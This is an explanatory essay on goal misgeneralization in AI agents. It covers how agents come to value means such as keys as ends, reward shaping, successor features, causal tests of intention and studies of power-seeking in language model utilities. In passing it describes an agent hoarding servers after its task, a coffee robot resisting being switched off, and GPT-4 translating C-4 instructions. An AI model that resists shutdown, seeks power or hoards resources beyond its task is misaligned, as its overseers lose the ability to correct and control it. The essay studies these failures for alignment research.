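The training levels contained twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels contained twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

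Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They examined the critic only in CoinRun, though, so the maze results show only what the actor learned. The behavior could also come from an actor that had merely learned an order of steps, such as gathering every key in sight and then opening chests. The detours also lost the agent fairly little reward, because with a discount of 0.999 per step, reaching a chest 100 steps late lowers its value by only about 10 percent.

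Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the maze with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels. They varied the share of training levels that instead had 10 keys and 3 chests, where collecting every key is a mistake. With standard training, which samples levels at random, agents overvalued keys until about 10 percent of the levels were of this second kind. In a different maze, a mouse had to learn to seek cheese and not the dish it usually lay on, and it did so once 1 percent of the levels had the cheese off the dish.

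Rare levels can fail to correct an agent because training is never perfect. Suppose that collecting useless keys makes the agent lose half its possible reward in levels with few chests. If those levels make up 1 percent of training, the habit lowers the agent's average reward by only half a percent, and training may well stop before removing it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that look for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns there. The strongest version calculated the best possible reward exactly and made edited copies of high-regret levels. It largely prevented the failure at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when the method estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own best past result, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training. An agent rarely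 does very well by luck when chests are scarce, so the method underestimated the regret of levels the agent handled badly.

### How a key gets its value

Learning from prediction errors gives value to a key even though keys never bring a reward directly. Suppose an agent beside a key picks it up, then opens a chest on the next step and receives a reward of 1. The critic starts with scores of 0, the discount is γ = 0.9 and the step size is one half.

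| Trip | Error on picking up the key | New score beside a key | Error on opening the chest | New score holding a key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trips | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the second trip, picking up the key already produces a positive error, because the critic now assigns a positive value to holding the key. The critic's scores settle at 0.9 before the agent picks up the key and 1 afterward.

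These scores don't determine what the critic has learned. It may have learned that a key is worth 1 if there is a chest to open, or that a key is worth 1 regardless. The two versions give the same values on every training level and differ only when no chest is left.

| Situation | Critic that tracks chests | Critic that has attached the value to keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beside a key, chest left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
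| Holding a key, chest left | 1 | 1 |
| Beside a key, no chest left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Holding a key, no chest left | 0 | 1 |

Picking up a useless key would not correct the critic in the last column. The critic predicts 0.9 beside the key, and the agent then reaches a state worth 0.9 × 1, so the error is 0. The correction comes later, while the agent holds the key and nothing happens. Each such step produces an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which lowers the score by 5 percent, so after ten steps the score is still 0.60. An agent that has stopped learning will never make this correction.

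Attribution on the training levels can also make an accurate critic look flawed. Ignoring the discount, the number of chests the agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests, so an accurate critic scores a level with 3 keys and 10 chests at 3. Removing one key lowers the score to 2, while removing one chest leaves it at 3. Ablation therefore attributes the whole score to the keys and none of it to the chests. Integrated gradients does the same, as it did with the scarcer gloves. An observer could easily conclude that the critic values keys for their own sake, even though removing all ten chests would lower the score to 0.

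Byrnes once concluded more broadly that brains make no deep distinction between instrumental and final preferences, because the computation looks the same whichever kind makes a thought attractive. His example was taking out his phone to check Twitter. At first, only the thought of Twitter made the plan attractive. Credit assignment then attached value to reaching for the phone, and he began taking it out without knowing why.

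He deleted the passage in January 2026. He wrote in his note on the change that he now considers everything in it wrong, confused or redundant with the rest of the post, but he did not say which parts were which. The phone example may still describe how habits form, but he no longer endorses it as evidence that the two kinds of preference are the same.

### A reward for keys that changes nothing

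Even knowing exactly how an agent behaves in every situation would not reveal whether keys or chests bring the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how designers can add rewards to speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. They showed that it is safe to add a reward of the form

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

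where the *potential* Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Let Φ be 1 when the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise. Picking up a key now brings a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Opening a chest uses up the key, so it brings 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. The agent now receives its entire reward for the key and nothing for the chest.

It still has no reason to collect useless keys. If no chest is left, picking up a key brings 0.9, but every later step with the key brings 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The discounted sum of those losses over all future steps is exactly 0.9, which cancels the initial gain.

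The cancellation is general. Over a sequence of states, the discounted extra rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ² × (γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it depends on where the agent is, not on what it does next. The value of each state s, and of every action available there, therefore shifts by −Φ(s). In the example, the value of holding a key falls from 1 to 0, and the value of standing beside one stays at 0.9.

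*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, proves this and notes that each action's advantage over the others stays the same. It also describes an extreme case in which the designer chooses the original value function as the potential, which makes the new value function 0 everywhere. An observer would then have nothing to divide in this critic's scores, although the best behavior is unchanged.

Other kinds of extra reward can change behavior. If the designer added 0.5 for each key picked up, and the agent could also drop keys, it could earn rewards forever by dropping the same key and picking it up again. With the potential, dropping a key brings −1, which after discounting cancels the 0.9 from picking it up. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other transformation guarantees that the best behavior stays the same unless the designer knows more about the environment.

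We also can't always tell from watching the agent learn whether it is rewarded for getting keys or began by assigning a high value to holding them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that score actions. One receives the extra rewards, and the other instead starts with scores that are higher by Φ. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates. If they choose actions according to differences between scores, as most methods do, each is as likely as the other to take any given action throughout learning.

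This limits what "valuing keys for their own sake" can mean. The phrase could mean that the reward arrives with the key, which no observation of behavior can establish. It could also mean that the agent will keep collecting keys when they lead to nothing. Behavior can show this, because no choice of potential turns a reward for chests into a reward for useless keys. The second meaning matters more to someone worried about an agent that hoards servers.

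### Mistaking value for reward

The potential is harmless because it rewards *changes* in a state's value, whereas rewarding the agent for *being* in a valuable state can be harmful. If holding a key gave a reward of 1 on every step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 could get a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 by never opening a chest, but only 1 by opening it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly valuing a means for its own sake can go. The agent starts in a common state that gives no reward, with only a small chance of leaving on each step. It then reaches an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where it can stay indefinitely or move to a goal state with a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

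Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose a designer knows that the instrumental state leads to good things and mistakenly gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. A full round then seems to earn about 0.21 per step, but staying in the instrumental state seems to earn 1 per step. The agent stays there and actually loses 1 per step, the worst result possible.

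Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, leads to the worst behavior if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit. They expect similar failures wherever the agent can rarely visit the real goal but can easily linger at a means to it, but haven't proved this. They also doubt that real learned rewards will exactly fit their definition of confusion as a weighted mix of reward and value.

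An AI that learns rewards from people's choices can make this mistake. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, an AI assistant can't tell whether she enjoys vegetables or wants to be healthy. It should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. A common learning method assumes that people who compare two short clips of behavior judge only the rewards within each clip. If they also consider where each clip leaves the agent, the method learns the wrong rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that for clips of a single step from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. So in the maze, if people sensibly prefer an agent with a key to one without, the agent would learn that holding a key is itself rewarding.

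### Taking away the end

The simplest test for terminal value is to remove the end and see whether the means keeps its value. If a key's score drops to 0 when no chests are left, that is good evidence that its value was instrumental, as long as the edit changed nothing else that matters. A score that doesn't drop is harder to interpret. For an agent trained with 3 keys and 10 chests, a level without chests is off-distribution. The agent may also fail to notice that the chests are gone, or expect more of them nearby. The means may also have other uses, so removing one end would leave the rest of its instrumental value in place. For example, an agent that still wants servers after finishing its task may expect to receive another task.

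Continued training can distinguish some of these cases. If only chests give reward, experience without chests should gradually reduce the value of a key, whether that value came from an overly simple critic or a false belief. If useless keys are themselves rewarded, their value should remain. But this test takes time and changes the agent under study. For a system that has stopped learning, the result would show what more training would do, which may not be what the observer wants to know.

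### Separating what is expected from what pays

*Successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues developed in 2017 from an earlier idea of Peter Dayan's, build part of the distinction into the critic. It computes a state's value as

V = ψ · w

Here ψ lists how much of each feature the agent expects to encounter from now on, discounting later encounters, and w lists the reward each feature brings. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives the value.

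In the maze, let the features be "pick up a key" and "open a chest". When the agent is beside a key and a chest is one step beyond it, ψ is (1, 0.9). If only chests are rewarded, w is (0, 1) and the value is 0.9. If only keys are rewarded, at 0.9 each, w is (0.9, 0) and the value is again 0.9. The following table shows what happens when the agent is beside a key and no chest is left.

| Agent | ψ (keys, chests) | w (keys, chests) | Value |
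| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants chests and knows there are none | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Wants chests and wrongly expects one | (1, 0.9) | (0, 1) | 0.9 |
| Wants keys | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |

An ordinary critic outputs only the last column, so an observer can't tell the agent with a false belief from the one that wants keys. Successor features let the observer tell them apart. Better information would stop the mistaken agent from collecting useless keys but would not affect the agent that wants them.

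Another benefit is that the critic can learn w from immediate rewards. In the maze, the reward arrives when a chest opens, not when the agent picks up a key, so the critic learns to credit chests. Immediate rewards would not separate the coin from the wall in CoinRun, because both are present when the reward arrives.

The method depends on the designer or the training process to supply the features, and if there is no feature for chests, it will credit their reward to the closest feature. The weights describe the reward the agent received, so a potential that moves the reward from chests to keys will change w without changing the best behavior. An observer also can't recover ψ and w from a critic that learned only a single number.

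### Guaranteeing an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal definition of intention. In its simplest form, an agent *intends* to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

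A full definition of intention has to allow for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 5, so she gains 7 by giving. If one benefit were guaranteed, she would get 4 by not giving, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, she would get 8 by not giving and would keep her money. Testing one benefit at a time would wrongly suggest that she intended none of them. Ward and colleagues instead look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would change her decision if guaranteed. Each benefit belongs to such a set, but the charity newsletter she also receives does not.

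Under this definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were going to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. A key meets both conditions whether it affects utility directly or through a chest.

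The same kind of intervention can still distinguish the two. If we guarantee that the chest will open but leave the key on the floor, an agent that wants keys only for chests will walk past it, while an agent that wants keys for their own sake will pick it up if the detour is short enough. Guaranteeing the key instead wouldn't distinguish the agents, because both would skip the detour.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version for cases where nobody can inspect the agent's beliefs. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They prove that this test agrees with the definition based on beliefs if the agent always responds optimally to such changes and switches only when it gains by doing so. By this test, the CoinRun agent that ignored a coin directly in front of it did not intend to get the coin.

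They also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 only urged them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it advised taking the aspirin, so its first answer was apparently intended to get the user help. In a game where its goal was to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word, but not when the user said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to make the user say "monkey", which shows that the test also detects intended means.

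The test can fail when an edit changes more than intended, as some edits to games do. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

### Means and ends in a language model's preferences

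An observer can estimate a language model's utility for each outcome from its choices between described outcomes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) explains that such utilities can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this missing link in the pattern of utilities. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states, and gave the probability of going from each starting state to each final one. Suppose one final state is worth 10 to the model and the other 0, and the first starting state leads to the better one 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. A model that values the starting states only as means should then value them at 7 and 2.

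For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues found the rewards on the final states that best reproduced the model's utilities and measured the remaining error. The error was much smaller for larger models. When they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the error stayed high, so fitting the rewards does not guarantee a low error.

They conclude that larger models value some states as means to an end. The results are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if a model had absorbed people's general liking for the first starting state from its training text. That liking would match the realistic probabilities but not invented ones, because people's preferences reflect how things usually turn out. A stronger test would be to tell the model that the starting state no longer leads to the good ending and check whether the utility the model assigns to that state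 falls.

The same gap affects their measurements of power-seeking. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Utility rose moderately with non-coercive power, and in the larger models it tended to fall with coercive power. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a model would show the same correlation whether it valued power only as a means or for its own sake.
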